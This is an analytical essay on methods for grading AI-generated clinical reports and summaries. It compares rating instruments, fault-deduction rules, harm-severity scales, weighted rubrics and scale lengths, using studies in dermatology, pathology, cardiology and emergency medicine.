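The choice between an overall mark and item scores may make little difference when the reports are similar. In *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes*, physicians graded 100 notes made with a dictation system and 100 ordinary ones, using the nine PDQI-9 items and a separate overall mark. The overall marks averaged 3.82 and 3.88 out of 5, close to the item averages of 3.87 and 3.91 (from sums of 34.82 and 35.17). Neither method showed a significant difference between the groups. However, these were average scores for human-made notes, and the most important case is the rare report with one serious error.

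A reasonable compromise is to ask specialists for an overall mark in a separate question, publish accuracy scores separately, and set a minimum accuracy score that a report must meet however well organized it is.

### Two other gradings in dermatology

Neither of the dermatology gradings below used a validated instrument, and each shows how the choice of dimensions limits what graders can record.

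In *A two-stage workflow for vitiligo diagnosis*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to recognise vitiligo, a disease that causes white patches of skin. They passed its findings to the language model DeepSeek R1, which wrote a report covering the diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, treatment and follow-up. Three vitiligo specialists scored the reports for 30 patients, half of whom had vitiligo, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fully acceptable).

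| Dimension | Mean score | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the diagnosis | 4.52 | 0.80 |
| Plausibility of the alternative diagnoses | 4.13 | 0.74 |
| Appropriateness of the treatment | 4.46 | 0.71 |
| Reasonableness of the follow-up plan | 4.51 | 0.77 |

Each dimension scores one quality of one of the report's four parts. This makes the results easy to act on, since they show that the list of alternatives is the weakest part. But it gives graders no obvious place to record an invented symptom or missing information. He and colleagues describe the grading as blinded, but the specialists had no clinicians' reports to compare with the drafts. The scores support the claim that specialists found the reports acceptable, but they don't show how the reports compare with a dermatologist's.

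*DermoGPT* (Ru, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used only two dimensions to score reference answers for testing a model that describes skin images and reasons towards a diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, drafted the answers for 900 cases. Two dermatology clinicians scored the drafts from 0 to 5 for morphological fidelity (whether the description matches the image) and reasoning validity (whether the argument is sound and rests on what the image shows). Mean scores ranged from 3.88 to 4.60, depending on the task.

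Scoring description and reasoning separately makes sense for reports based on images, because a report can describe a mole correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. But the anchors blur this distinction by defining the top score for both dimensions as "fully accurate and logically rigorous" and the bottom score for both as severe errors, such as a major misdiagnosis or hallucinated features. A grader who followed these definitions literally would give a draft 0 for reasoning because its description included an invented feature. The scoring instructions alone could therefore produce what looks like a halo effect.

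### Criticism of PDQI-9 for AI notes

Researchers still often use PDQI-9, an instrument from 2012, to score AI notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, blinded clinicians scored AI and physician notes made from the same recordings. The paper favors PDQI-9 over a rival because it does not depend on particular contents and so suits any specialty. That flexibility is a weakness in a case like pemphigus, because PDQI-9 has no item that would lead a grader to check for the date of the last rituximab dose.

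In *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, Swanson and Gupta applied PDQI-9 to 84 pairs of notes in four specialties. Graders could not agree on what counted as a hallucination, and their accuracy scores were unreliable. Swanson and Gupta argue that the instrument is suited to detecting the failings of human notes, and that its score can fail to reflect a wrong dose in a well-organized note.

Swanson and Gupta work for Suki, which sells AI scribes, the software that writes such notes. Suki therefore has a commercial interest in how buyers judge its product, and its public summary omits the agreement figures behind its conclusions. Some of Swanson and Gupta's argument still holds. Stetson and colleagues validated PDQI-9 on only nine hospital notes and called for trials elsewhere. The claim about the wrong dose is too strong, because the "accurate" item is meant to catch such an error, but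 the 42-point example above shows how little the error can affect the total.

Other evidence suggests that some items are of little use for scoring AI text. No summary in the PDSQI-9 study scored 1 for comprehensibility, even though the developers had tried to produce bad ones. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, comprehensibility had the highest average (4.6 out of 5) and thoroughness the lowest (3.9). Language models rarely write unclear sentences, so a clarity item mostly adds points to the total.

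Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), who had no scribe software to sell, reached a similar verdict earlier on different grounds in *The PDQI-9 score is not useful in evaluating (scribe) note quality*. They studied emergency departments where human scribes wrote physicians' notes at the bedside. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for judging AI documentation, cites their study as a reason to treat PDQI-9 as a baseline for outpatient notes and to add other instruments in faster settings. The study is evidence against using PDQI-9 in emergency medicine, but it is not evidence about AI errors.

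Many researchers respond by adding items. The version in *Democratizing cost-effective, agentic artificial intelligence to multilingual medical summarization through knowledge distillation* includes freedom from bias, freedom from hallucinations and correct grammar. Naming hallucinations may help graders, but that item overlaps with the one for accuracy. One invented statement can therefore lower the score on both items, and excellent grammar then makes up for some of the lost points.

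PDSQI-9 is the better starting point for AI summaries, mainly because it defines what a 2 for accuracy means. Its developers tested it on summaries of three to five notes, written for a doctor seeing a new patient. The pemphigus summaries, however, covered an average of 18 visits, and in the developers' data the physicians disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were longer.

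## How many points a fault costs

PDSQI-9 has a written description for each score. Yilmaz and colleagues gave their dermatologists a shorter instruction, to typically deduct 1 to 2 points for each fault. Graders can apply this rule consistently only if they agree on what counts as one fault and how many points to deduct for it, and the paper gives little guidance on either.

### The rule as a formula

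For a report with n faults, the rule is

score = max(lowest mark, top mark − (p1 + p2 + … + pn))

where p1 to pn are the points that the grader takes off for each fault. In the pemphigus study, the top mark was 10 and each p was typically 1 or 2. The "max" keeps the score from falling below the bottom of the scale. If the lowest mark is 1 and every fault costs 2 points, a draft with five faults and a draft with nine both score 1.

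A draft with one fault scores 8 or 9, depending on the grader's choice, and a draft with three faults scores between 4 and 7. So the rule is least precise for drafts with several faults, which a hospital most needs to identify.

The drafts' mean accuracy scores of 7.93 and 8.20 imply that the graders took off about 2 points on average. If they followed the formula, they found one or two faults per draft.

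That is fewer than the retrieval test would suggest. The model got 80.56% of the dates right in that test. At that rate, it would make 1.75 date errors per draft across the summary's nine dated items, and the average accuracy score would be between 6.5 and 8.25 before deductions for other faults. The published averages are near the top of that range. This comparison is rough because the retrieval test covered only one of the nine dates, the last rituximab dose.

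### What graders have to decide for themselves

Yilmaz and colleagues did not say when to deduct 1 point for a fault and when to deduct 2. A grader might decide by danger to the patient, by how sure they are that the statement is wrong, or by how easily a reader would notice the error. Whichever they choose, 2 points is a low maximum, because a dangerous error such as a wrong hepatitis result would lose the report no more points than two slightly wrong dates for eye examinations. The word "typically" allows a larger deduction, but the paper does not describe when to make one.

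Graders also have to decide whether to deduct points for a repeated mistake once or each time it appears. The pemphigus template makes repetition likely because it asks for the last rituximab date and then for all treatments with their dates. If the model gets the year wrong, the error will probably appear in both places, and the report could lose 1 to 4 points. Deducting once seems fairer because the model made one mistake, but a reader who compares the two entries will see that they match and may trust the wrong year more.

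The instruction also leaves open which of the three scores to reduce for a fault. On average, the dermatologists took off about 1.5 points for usefulness and between 1.8 and 2.1 for accuracy, so they probably counted most faults against both.

How many points a report loses for omissions depends on how important a missing item must be before it counts. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts only missing information that is necessary for safe and effective care. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the primary care consultations. They found 1,712 sentences with relevant information that the notes had left out, but thought that only 286 of these omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.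 Deducting for every relevant omission would have taken off points six times as often as deducting only for the serious ones.

Finally, graders need to know whether to allow a longer report more faults. The pemphigus drafts were about twice as long as the clinicians' reports, so a draft with two faults would have about as many per word as a clinician's report with one, but would lose twice as many points. Dividing faults by length would remove this disadvantage but reward padding, because adding a hundred harmless words would nearly halve the error rate of a short report. The correct sentences around a wrong date do not help a doctor who acts on it. A longer report also already has an advantage under the rule, since it usually omits less. It seems better to count faults per report and score conciseness separately.

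The unit of counting matters just as much when comparing studies. *CARE* (2026), which describes software for flagging doubtful passages in medical summaries, cites hallucination rates of 1% to 2% from one study and 42% from another. The low figure comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). The high figure comes from Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, and is the share of summaries that contained at least one hallucination. Asgari and colleagues' 191 sentences came from 450 notes, so as many as 42% of those notes could have contained a hallucination. The two rates may therefore describe similar performance.

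### Two published drafts, marked twice

The two sample drafts in the pemphigus paper show how much these decisions can change a mark. Yilmaz and colleagues did not publish the dermatologists' marks for individual drafts, so the marks below are illustrative. The strict grader takes off 2 points for every wrong or missing entry. The lenient grader takes off 1 point per mistake, counts a repeated mistake once, and takes nothing off for an entry if the rest of the draft makes the right answer clear.

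One draft describes a patient with pemphigus vulgaris who took steroids from 2008 to 2010 and has been well since. The other describes a patient with pemphigus herpetiformis, a rarer type, who was still taking 32 mg of a steroid a day.

| Draft | Fault | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgaris | Disease activity is "remission"; the original has complete remission off therapy | 2 | 0 |
| Vulgaris | Bone density T-score of −1.4 called normal | 2 | 1 |
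| Vulgaris | No adverse events; the original has "yes" | 2 | 1 |
| Vulgaris | No steroid complications; the original lists Cushingoid appearance | 2 | 0 |
| Vulgaris | **Mark out of 10** | **2** | **8** |
| Herpetiformis | Disease activity is "remission"; the original has partial remission on treatment | 2 | 1 |
| Herpetiformis | Date of last blood count missing | 2 | 1 |
| Herpetiformis | No safety events; the original has "yes" | 2 | 0 |
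| Herpetiformis | Date of a dose reduction falls before the drug was restarted | 2 | 0 |
| Herpetiformis | **Mark out of 10** | **2** | **8** |

In the vulgaris draft, the lenient grader forgives the incomplete label for disease activity because the draft adds that the patient has had no new lesions and no medication since 2010. Both entries on side effects are faulty because the model listed the patient's Cushingoid appearance (the rounded face and changed body shape that steroids can produce) under other illnesses instead of attributing it to the steroid. The strict grader deducts points for both.

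The T-score compares a patient's bone density with that of healthy young adults. Yilmaz and colleagues define a score below −1 as osteopenia, or mild bone loss, so −1.4 is not normal. They put that definition in the prompt about bone loss but not in the summary prompt, which may explain the mistake. A grader who compared the draft only with the original would have missed it, because the original gives the date of the scan but not the result.

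In the herpetiformis draft, the model entered "NA" for the last blood count, although the original gives 3 December 2009. It also listed anemia, which doctors diagnose from a blood count, among the patient's other illnesses. The impossible date is in the dose reduction to 32 mg "by 12.03.09", which the draft places after a restart on "30.07.09". Read with the day first, the reduction comes four months before the restart. The model probably swapped the day and month of the visit on 3 December, and a lenient grader might assume that a reader would work this out. The same grader would also forgive the denial of safety events because the draft later names osteopenia as a suspected steroid complication.

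The two graders are six points apart on both drafts, and a very strict grader could give either one the lowest mark. In the vulgaris draft, the model labelled a possible date error as a copy-paste error. In the herpetiformis draft, it left out the year the first course of steroids ended, although the prompt asked for it. If the two drafts are typical, the dermatologists' averages of around 8 suggest they marked leniently.

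Both graders also give the two drafts the same mark, although the figure caption presents the vulgaris draft as good and the herpetiformis draft as poor. Slightly different grading choices would give them different marks. But the caption's judgment is based on how much worse it is to call the disease in remission when the patient still has erosions and takes a substantial dose of steroids, and the rule does not account for this.

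The originals would also lose points under the strict reading. The vulgaris original does not list osteopenia as a side effect. The herpetiformis original says "partial remission on treatment". The study's definitions require minimal treatment for that term, such as 10 mg of prednisone a day, but this patient was taking 32 mg of a steroid.

### Counting faults and scoring quality separately

Graders can avoid some of these problems by recording faults and quality separately. Lucassen, Moonemans and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pathology Report Generation and Multimodal Representation Learning for Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, which tested a model that writes reports on moles and melanomas from tissue slides. A pathologist read the model's report and the original for each of 50 cases, without knowing which was which, and counted factual errors, unverifiable statements, omissions and repeated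 phrases. The pathologist also scored each report from 1 (mostly inaccurate and not a useful starting point) to 5 (ready for use with little or no change).

| Cases | Factual errors per report, draft and original | Score, draft and original |
|---|---|---|
| 25 common moles | 0.4 and 0.4 | 4.5 and 4.6 |
| 25 other lesions | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3.0 and 4.5 |

Here the deduction for a fault can be estimated from the data. For the less common lesions, the drafts had two more factual errors than the originals and scored 1.5 points lower, or about 0.75 points per error. The true deduction per error was probably smaller, because these drafts also had more omissions and repeated phrases. Only one pathologist graded the reports, so the figure mostly reflects that person's standards. A larger study could estimate the deduction for each type of fault from many graders' marks instead of fixing it in advance.

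The pathologist found no unverifiable statements in any of the drafts. Lucassen and colleagues had removed findings not visible on the standard slides, such as molecular test results, from the training reports, so the model had fewer examples that could teach it to invent them.

Separate counts can also show a difference that doesn't appear in the overall score. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 attending physicians graded the physician-written and AI-written discharge summaries for 100 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Each summary received two reviews, and the reviewers were not told who had written it.

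| Measure | AI drafts | Physicians' originals |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness, 1 to 5 | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Harm score per error, 0 to 7 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm score for the whole summary, 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The drafts had 60% more errors, but the difference in overall quality could have been due to chance (P = .21). Under the pemphigus rule, the drafts would have averaged about 7.1 out of 10 and the originals 8.2 at 1 point per error, or about 4.2 and 6.4 at 2 points. The gap would have been 12% to 24% of the scale, compared with 2.5% in the physicians' overall marks.

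The physicians' mild verdict has reasonable explanations. Most errors were minor, and the drafts had only one more error with a potential for permanent harm than the originals (six against five). The drafts were also shorter and clearer. An overall mark is meant to include such advantages, but a hospital that looked only at that mark would not learn that its doctors had more errors to correct. The average harm per error doesn't show this either. It was the same for both groups, although the harm score for whole summaries was more than twice as high for the drafts.

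Asking reviewers directly whether they trust a report can also reveal differences that don't show up in total scores. In the Dutch comparison by Mehri and colleagues, drafts and originals had the same median total of 14 out of 15, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the originals and only 85.3% of the drafts. Nine of the 292 drafts (3.1%) were bad enough to reject.

### Scoring by clinical consequences

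Tran and colleagues graded errors by how they could affect the patient's care. Pathologists at hospitals in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands used a scale from 0 to 5 to score skin tissue reports written by the HistoGPT model. A 5 meant beyond expectation, a 4 highly accurate, and a 3 minor variations without clinical impact. A 2 meant variations that could have a clinical impact, a 1 minimally accurate, and a 0 completely inaccurate.

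The most serious error largely determines the score, whereas under the deduction rule the points add up. A report with the wrong essential diagnosis gets 0 if that would affect treatment, however good the rest is. Tran and colleagues told the pathologists to ignore differences in wording and format, and gave examples of near misses. Confusing two similar harmless growths, verrucous keratosis and seborrheic keratosis, earned a 3, while mistaking a viral wart for seborrheic keratosis earned a 2.

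The clinical impact of an error depends on where the patient lives. At the Mayo Clinic, HistoGPT's reports on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, got a 5 in 24 of 25 cases. At the Dutch hospital, they got only a 2 in 15 of 26 cases, partly because the model sometimes called a solid tumor superficial. Dutch regional guidelines recommend non-invasive treatment for superficial tumors, so this error could have led to the wrong treatment. The Dutch pathologists gave a 3 or higher to 13 of 50 Dutch reports, while the American and German pathologists gave a 3 or higher to 33 and 27 of the same reports. Part of that gap arose because the Dutch pathologists also marked down awkward translations of medical terms, despite being told to ignore wording.

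Tran and colleagues describe the reports on the most common tumors as accurate because their average score was 2 or higher, but by the paper's own definition only a score above 2 indicates an acceptable diagnosis.

This kind of scale suits a pathology report, where most of the value lies in one diagnosis. It suits a pemphigus summary less well, because the summary has 17 items and a reader may need any of them. For such reports, judging the severity of each fault separately makes more sense.

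Asgari and colleagues classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 (44%) were major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

The classes were useful for improving the software. After a change of prompt, major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Adding a step in which the model first extracted facts from the transcript raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. The fall from 4 to 1 involves very small numbers, but the rise from 4 to 25 is large enough to take seriously.

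Asgari and colleagues also conclude that they brought major errors below the rate reported for notes written by people. That comparison is weak because the human rate they cite, at least one error and four omissions per note, probably includes many minor errors. It comes from a study that did not assess how the errors affected patient safety. Most of the Asgari paper's authors work at Tortus AI, which sells note-writing software.

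Williams and colleagues used a finer scale to grade errors in GPT-4's summaries of emergency physicians' notes on 100 visits. Pairs of trainee doctors searched the summaries for errors, and one senior emergency physician then scored each error's potential for harm. Williams's team adapted the scale from one by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which the UCSF study also adapted.

| Score | Potential consequence |
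|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm, including lifelong injury or greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

Levels 4 and 5 overlap, since both include lifelong injury. The average is also hard to interpret, because one potentially fatal error counts the same as seven that cause mild distress. The errors averaged 0.57, but three scored 4 or higher. GPT-4 omitted that staff had activated the emergency stroke protocol for one patient and left out another patient's eye pressure, and both omissions scored 4. The worst error, a 6, was a statement that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

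The migraine error may not reflect how the model would behave in a hospital. Williams and colleagues used notes from which software had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 filled a gap with its own guess. Guesses of this kind were the most common hallucination in the study, with 15 cases. In a hospital, the model would see the full note. Williams and colleagues also added the harm analysis after the main study, and only one physician scored it, so there is no way to tell whether another would have agreed.

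Few studies score harm, although it is what hospitals most need to know about. Khoruzhaya and colleagues point out that only one of the 30 summarization studies in Bednarczyk and colleagues' review analysed the potential harm from errors. Researchers who score harm should publish the number of serious errors as well as the average. In one pilot study cited in the review *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, 5.3% of 356 AI-drafted notes had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it. The median share of the text that clinicians edited was only 9%, so an average over all the text would have looked good.

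### Weighted rubrics

A weighted rubric deducts a fixed number of points for each error, depending on its severity class. A well-established example from translation research is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types that professional translators mark in a text. A widely used version that Google researchers published in 2021 deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage that bears no relation to the source. The researchers average the penalties over the segments of the text so that a long text isn't penalized for its length, but this lets correct segments dilute the penalty for a serious error.

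Point values like these would give the two pemphigus drafts different scores if we apply Asgari and colleagues' definition of a major error to the faults for which the lenient grader deducted points. The two faults in the vulgaris draft probably wouldn't change the treatment of a patient who had been well without drugs for years, so that draft would lose 1 + 1 = 2 points. In the herpetiformis draft, "remission" could lead a doctor to lower the steroid dose too soon, which makes it a major error. The missing blood count is a minor error, so that draft would lose 5 + 1 = 6 points. These totals match the verdict in the caption, although another dermatologist might sort the faults differently.

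HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models answer health questions, has point values for individual items instead of classes. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each of 5,000 conversations and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Positive points are for things the answer should contain, and negative points are for things it should not. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the highest possible total.

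For pemphigus summaries, dermatologists could decide how much each missing item matters for each patient before reading any draft. The last rituximab date might be worth 10 points for a patient who is due for another course and 2 for one who has recovered. But someone would have to read every patient's record and write the list of criteria, which is much of the work the model is supposed to save. The criteria would also cover only the faults that the dermatologists anticipated, so graders would still need to search for unexpected invented details.

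Researchers can also report each serious problem separately, without deducting points for it. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, had genetics experts rate AI-written reports on three-level scales, with separate ratings for fabricated content, potential clinical risk and overall acceptability. They compared AI systems only with each other, not with clinicians. In reports on whether a genetic finding should affect treatment, 67.9% of those by the researchers' own system got the top rating for acceptability, compared with 23.1% and 17.9% for its two competitors. The three systems did about equally well at avoiding fabrication, which a single combined score could not have shown, so the difference in acceptability must have come from something else, such as the use of evidence.

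### What an omission should cost

The pemphigus rule deducts the same range of points for an invented statement as for a missing one. Invented statements attract more attention, but several studies found that omissions were more common or lowered a report's quality more.

In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested reports on coronary angiograms, X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Two cardiologists made 365 evaluations, each of a single report, without knowing whether the model or the cardiologist who performed the procedure had written it.

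| Outcome | AI drafts (174) | Originals (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 24% | 12% |
| Invented finding | 17% | 14% |
| Important finding missed | 24% | 16% |
| Most important narrowing correctly identified | 67% | 89% |

The rate of invented findings was about the same for both groups. The difference in missed findings was larger, though on its own it could be due to chance (P = 0.088). The last row is stronger evidence (P = 0.001). Harrabi and colleagues report that missing a serious narrowing near the start of an artery accounted for almost every unacceptable draft.

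Other studies found similar results. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, which covers hospital records of patients with acute poisoning, two models averaged 1.45 and 1.62 omissions per record, compared with 0.68 for physicians, while fabrication rates did not differ significantly. In Williams and colleagues' study, omissions also had a higher average harm score than hallucinations (0.67 against 0.42). In the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that there were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

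Physicians who used AI chart summaries in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* complained more often about missing or confusing information than about hallucinations. But hallucinations can still be harmful. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could have led to the wrong treatment.

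The price of each fault also affects which faults developers will try to avoid. Harrabi and colleagues' model estimates the probability that each section of an artery has a serious narrowing, and the report mentions a narrowing only if the probability is at least 0.50. A lower threshold would produce fewer omissions and more inventions. If a graders' rule takes off a points for an invention and b points for an omission, and the probabilities are accurate, the best mark comes from mentioning a narrowing whenever its probability exceeds

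a / (a + b)

If omissions and inventions carry the same penalty, the threshold is 0.50, the value Harrabi and colleagues used. If an omission is penalized four times as heavily as an invention, the threshold falls to 0.20.

In their data, 7.7% of cases had a serious narrowing of the left main artery, which supplies most of the heart muscle. At the 0.50 threshold, the model found 51% of these narrowings, and 68% of the narrowings it reported were real. At a lower threshold that balances the two kinds of error, it found 87%, but only 32% of the narrowings it reported were real. In 1,000 patients, that is about 38 missed narrowings and 18 false ones at the higher threshold, and 10 missed and 142 false ones at the lower threshold.

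If all faults lose the same number of points, the higher threshold scores much better, with 56 faults against 152 for the lower one. The lower threshold scores better only if an omission loses at least four and a half times as many points as an invention. Many cardiologists would probably accept that weighting for the left main artery, where a missed narrowing can be fatal and a second look at the film can rule out a false one.

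## Five points or ten

Yilmaz and colleagues chose a ten-point scale to suit their deduction rule. They expected AI drafts to contain many kinds of faults, and they argue that a narrower scale would have reflected the deductions less well and made it harder to tell near-correct drafts from clearly incorrect ones. Van Veen and colleagues and many others used five points. If Yilmaz and colleagues are right, these five-point scales may have hidden differences that matter to patients.

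The argument depends on four premises:

1. Faults differ in gravity. An eye examination dated a month late matters less than an invented hepatitis result.
2. Graders can put a number on the difference, so that a minor fault costs 1 point and a serious one 2.
3. Drafts often contain several faults.
4. Five points leave too little room for deductions of this size, so that different reports end up with the same mark.

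Few people would dispute that some faults are more serious than others. The UCSF study supports the third premise, since its AI discharge summaries averaged 2.91 errors each. The premise about room follows from arithmetic. It is doubtful that graders consistently separate minor faults from serious ones, because Yilmaz and colleagues did not tell them how.

### How much room each scale has

A report can lose nine points on a scale from 1 to 10 and four on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how many faults take a perfect report to the lowest mark.

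| Cost of each fault | Scale of 1 to 5 | Scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 faults | 9 faults |
| 2 points | 2 faults | 5 faults |

A draft with three serious faults would score 4 out of 10. If graders kept the same deductions of 1 and 2 points on the five-point scale, it would score 1, the same as a draft with two serious faults or with six. Real drafts often have enough faults to reach that minimum.

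A researcher could instead merge the ten points into five, so that 10 and 9 become 5, 8 and 7 become 4, and so on. This erases some one-point deductions.

| One-point deduction out of ten | After folding | Still visible? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | 5 to 5 | no |
| 9 to 8 | 5 to 4 | yes |
| 8 to 7 | 4 to 4 | no |
| 7 to 6 | 4 to 3 | yes |
| 6 to 5 | 3 to 3 | no |
| 5 to 4 | 3 to 2 | yes |
| 4 to 3 | 2 to 2 | no |
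| 3 to 2 | 2 to 1 | yes |
| 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | no |

On the five-point scale, five of the nine one-point deductions disappear, including the one that separates a flawless report from a report with one minor fault. A two-point deduction always lowers the score by one step. Minor faults are treated inconsistently, because the first doesn't lower the score but the second lowers it as much as a serious fault would.

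Neither version supports the claim about near-correct and clearly incorrect drafts. Suppose a draft with one minor fault scores 9 out of ten and a draft with three serious faults scores 4. Folding changes these scores to 5 and 2, and using the original deductions on a five-point scale gives 4 and 1, so both methods keep the drafts well apart. Folding merges good reports with slightly better ones. The original deductions instead give bad and worse reports the same minimum score, which a hospital might not mind much, since it would reject both.

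### Half points, unused numbers and noise

A simple way around the problem is to halve the deductions. If graders may use half points, a scale from 1 to 5 has nine possible marks. A grader then deducts half a point for a minor fault and a full point for a serious one, so a report reaches the bottom after eight minor faults or four serious ones, compared with nine and five on the ten-point scale. The two scales work almost the same way because the number of marks a grader can choose from matters more than the highest mark.

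Researchers can also get more steps by adding scores. Mehri and colleagues' three five-point scores sum to a total with 13 possible values.

Another objection to a ten-point scale is that graders may use only the top few numbers. The pemphigus paper does not report the spread of its marks, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The accuracy marks from the two evaluations differed by 0.27, with p = 0.133. With 30 patients, this implies that the gaps between the two marks for the same draft had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Combined with the agreement figures, that puts the standard deviation of individual marks at a little over 1 point. With averages around 8, most marks must have been 7, 8 or 9, and few were probably below 6. The dermatologists seem to have used their ten-point scale much as if it had five points, running from 6 to 10.

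That weakens the case for using a ten-point scale in this study, though that isn't necessarily a fault in the scale, since the lower half is for bad drafts and this study may have had few.

If two marks for the same draft typically differ by about a point, an 8 and a 9 do not show that one draft has one more minor fault than the other. Such errors partly cancel out in an average over 30 drafts, so the extra steps on a ten-point scale do no harm unless they make graders less consistent. For about a century, psychologists have studied whether they do.

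### Research on the number of response options

The usual recommendation is about seven points, though the evidence is more mixed than its popularity suggests. *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, 1985) simulated pairs of raters scoring 200 subjects on scales with 2 to 100 points, running each condition 10,000 times. Agreement, measured with the ICC, rose steeply up to seven points and then hardly at all. When raters gave exactly the same score 60% of the time, the ICC was 0.54 at seven points and 0.59 at a hundred.

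The simulation probably makes wide scales look better than they are. Cicchetti and colleagues held the rate of exact agreement constant as the scale grew, but two people who agree exactly on 60% of their marks out of five would agree exactly less often when marking out of a hundred. They also limited their conclusion to cases where the researcher has no good reason to prefer a particular number of points and the quality being rated varies continuously. A deduction rule is arguably a good reason to prefer a particular number, so the advice to use seven points may not apply to Yilmaz and colleagues.

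Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 respondents, mostly students, to rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings.

| Measure | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points | 10 points | 101 points |
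|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between first and second ratings | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with an overall rating | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| "Ease of use", 0 to 100 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 74.1 |
| Could express feelings adequately, 0 to 100 | 40.0 | 63.7 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 79.3 |

In Preston and Colman's study, the three-point scale did worst on most measures. Ratings barely improved between five points and ten, and none of the differences in reliability or validity was statistically significant, but respondents clearly felt that ten points let them say more. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points in general, and five or even three where people are short of time. Their figures describe how consistently each person reported their own opinions, not whether two specialists would give the same report the same mark.

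Other simulations show a similar limit. In *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, Bandalos and Enders found that gains in reliability peaked at five or seven points.

Most simulations of this kind assume that a rater is equally precise on any scale. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, dropped that assumption. In their model, each person has a true value, the rater perceives it with random error, and the scale cuts the perceived value into equal steps. When the error stayed the same on every scale, accuracy improved with more points and levelled off between five and ten. When the error grew with the number of points, accuracy peaked and then fell. The peak was at seven points if the error grew slowly, five if it grew at a medium rate and four if it grew fast.

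In all three of these conditions, the error on a ten-point scale was twice that on a five-point scale. Sun and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that error grows with the number of points, which is easy to believe for a hundred-point scale but less obvious for specialists who deduct a point per fault. If they are really counting faults and not estimating a position on a line, a ten-point scale should not make them less precise.

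Experiments with real people have also given mixed results. Sun and colleagues cite one in which a personality questionnaire worked less well with a sliding 0 to 100 scale than with six options, and another in which sliding scales for mood predicted mental health problems better than seven-point scales did. They advise researchers who change the response format of a tested questionnaire to test it again.

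In a newer experiment, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items, including 25 text summaries, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on all three. The reliability of the students' average score was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively, which works out at about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student. Agreement between the students and AI graders was also lowest on the scale of 0 to 10, at 0.805, compared with 0.853 on 0 to 5 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

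This is weak evidence against ten points. Nearly all of the drop in the students' reliability came from the six men, whose reliability fell from 0.904 with five points to 0.836 with ten, while the women's stayed at 0.93. There is no obvious reason why ten points should be worse than both five and a hundred, and a few inconsistent raters could produce the pattern.

None of these researchers studied specialists grading clinical reports. Together, their results suggest that three or four points are too few, that five is slightly worse than seven or ten, and that seven and ten differ little. Ten points is a defensible choice for the pemphigus study, but the claim that a smaller range would have spoiled the results is stronger than the evidence supports.

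### A five-point scale that filled up at the top

The Dutch comparison of discharge summaries shows a different weakness of short scales, the ceiling effect. When most reports get one of the top two marks, the scale cannot show which of them are better. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their data.

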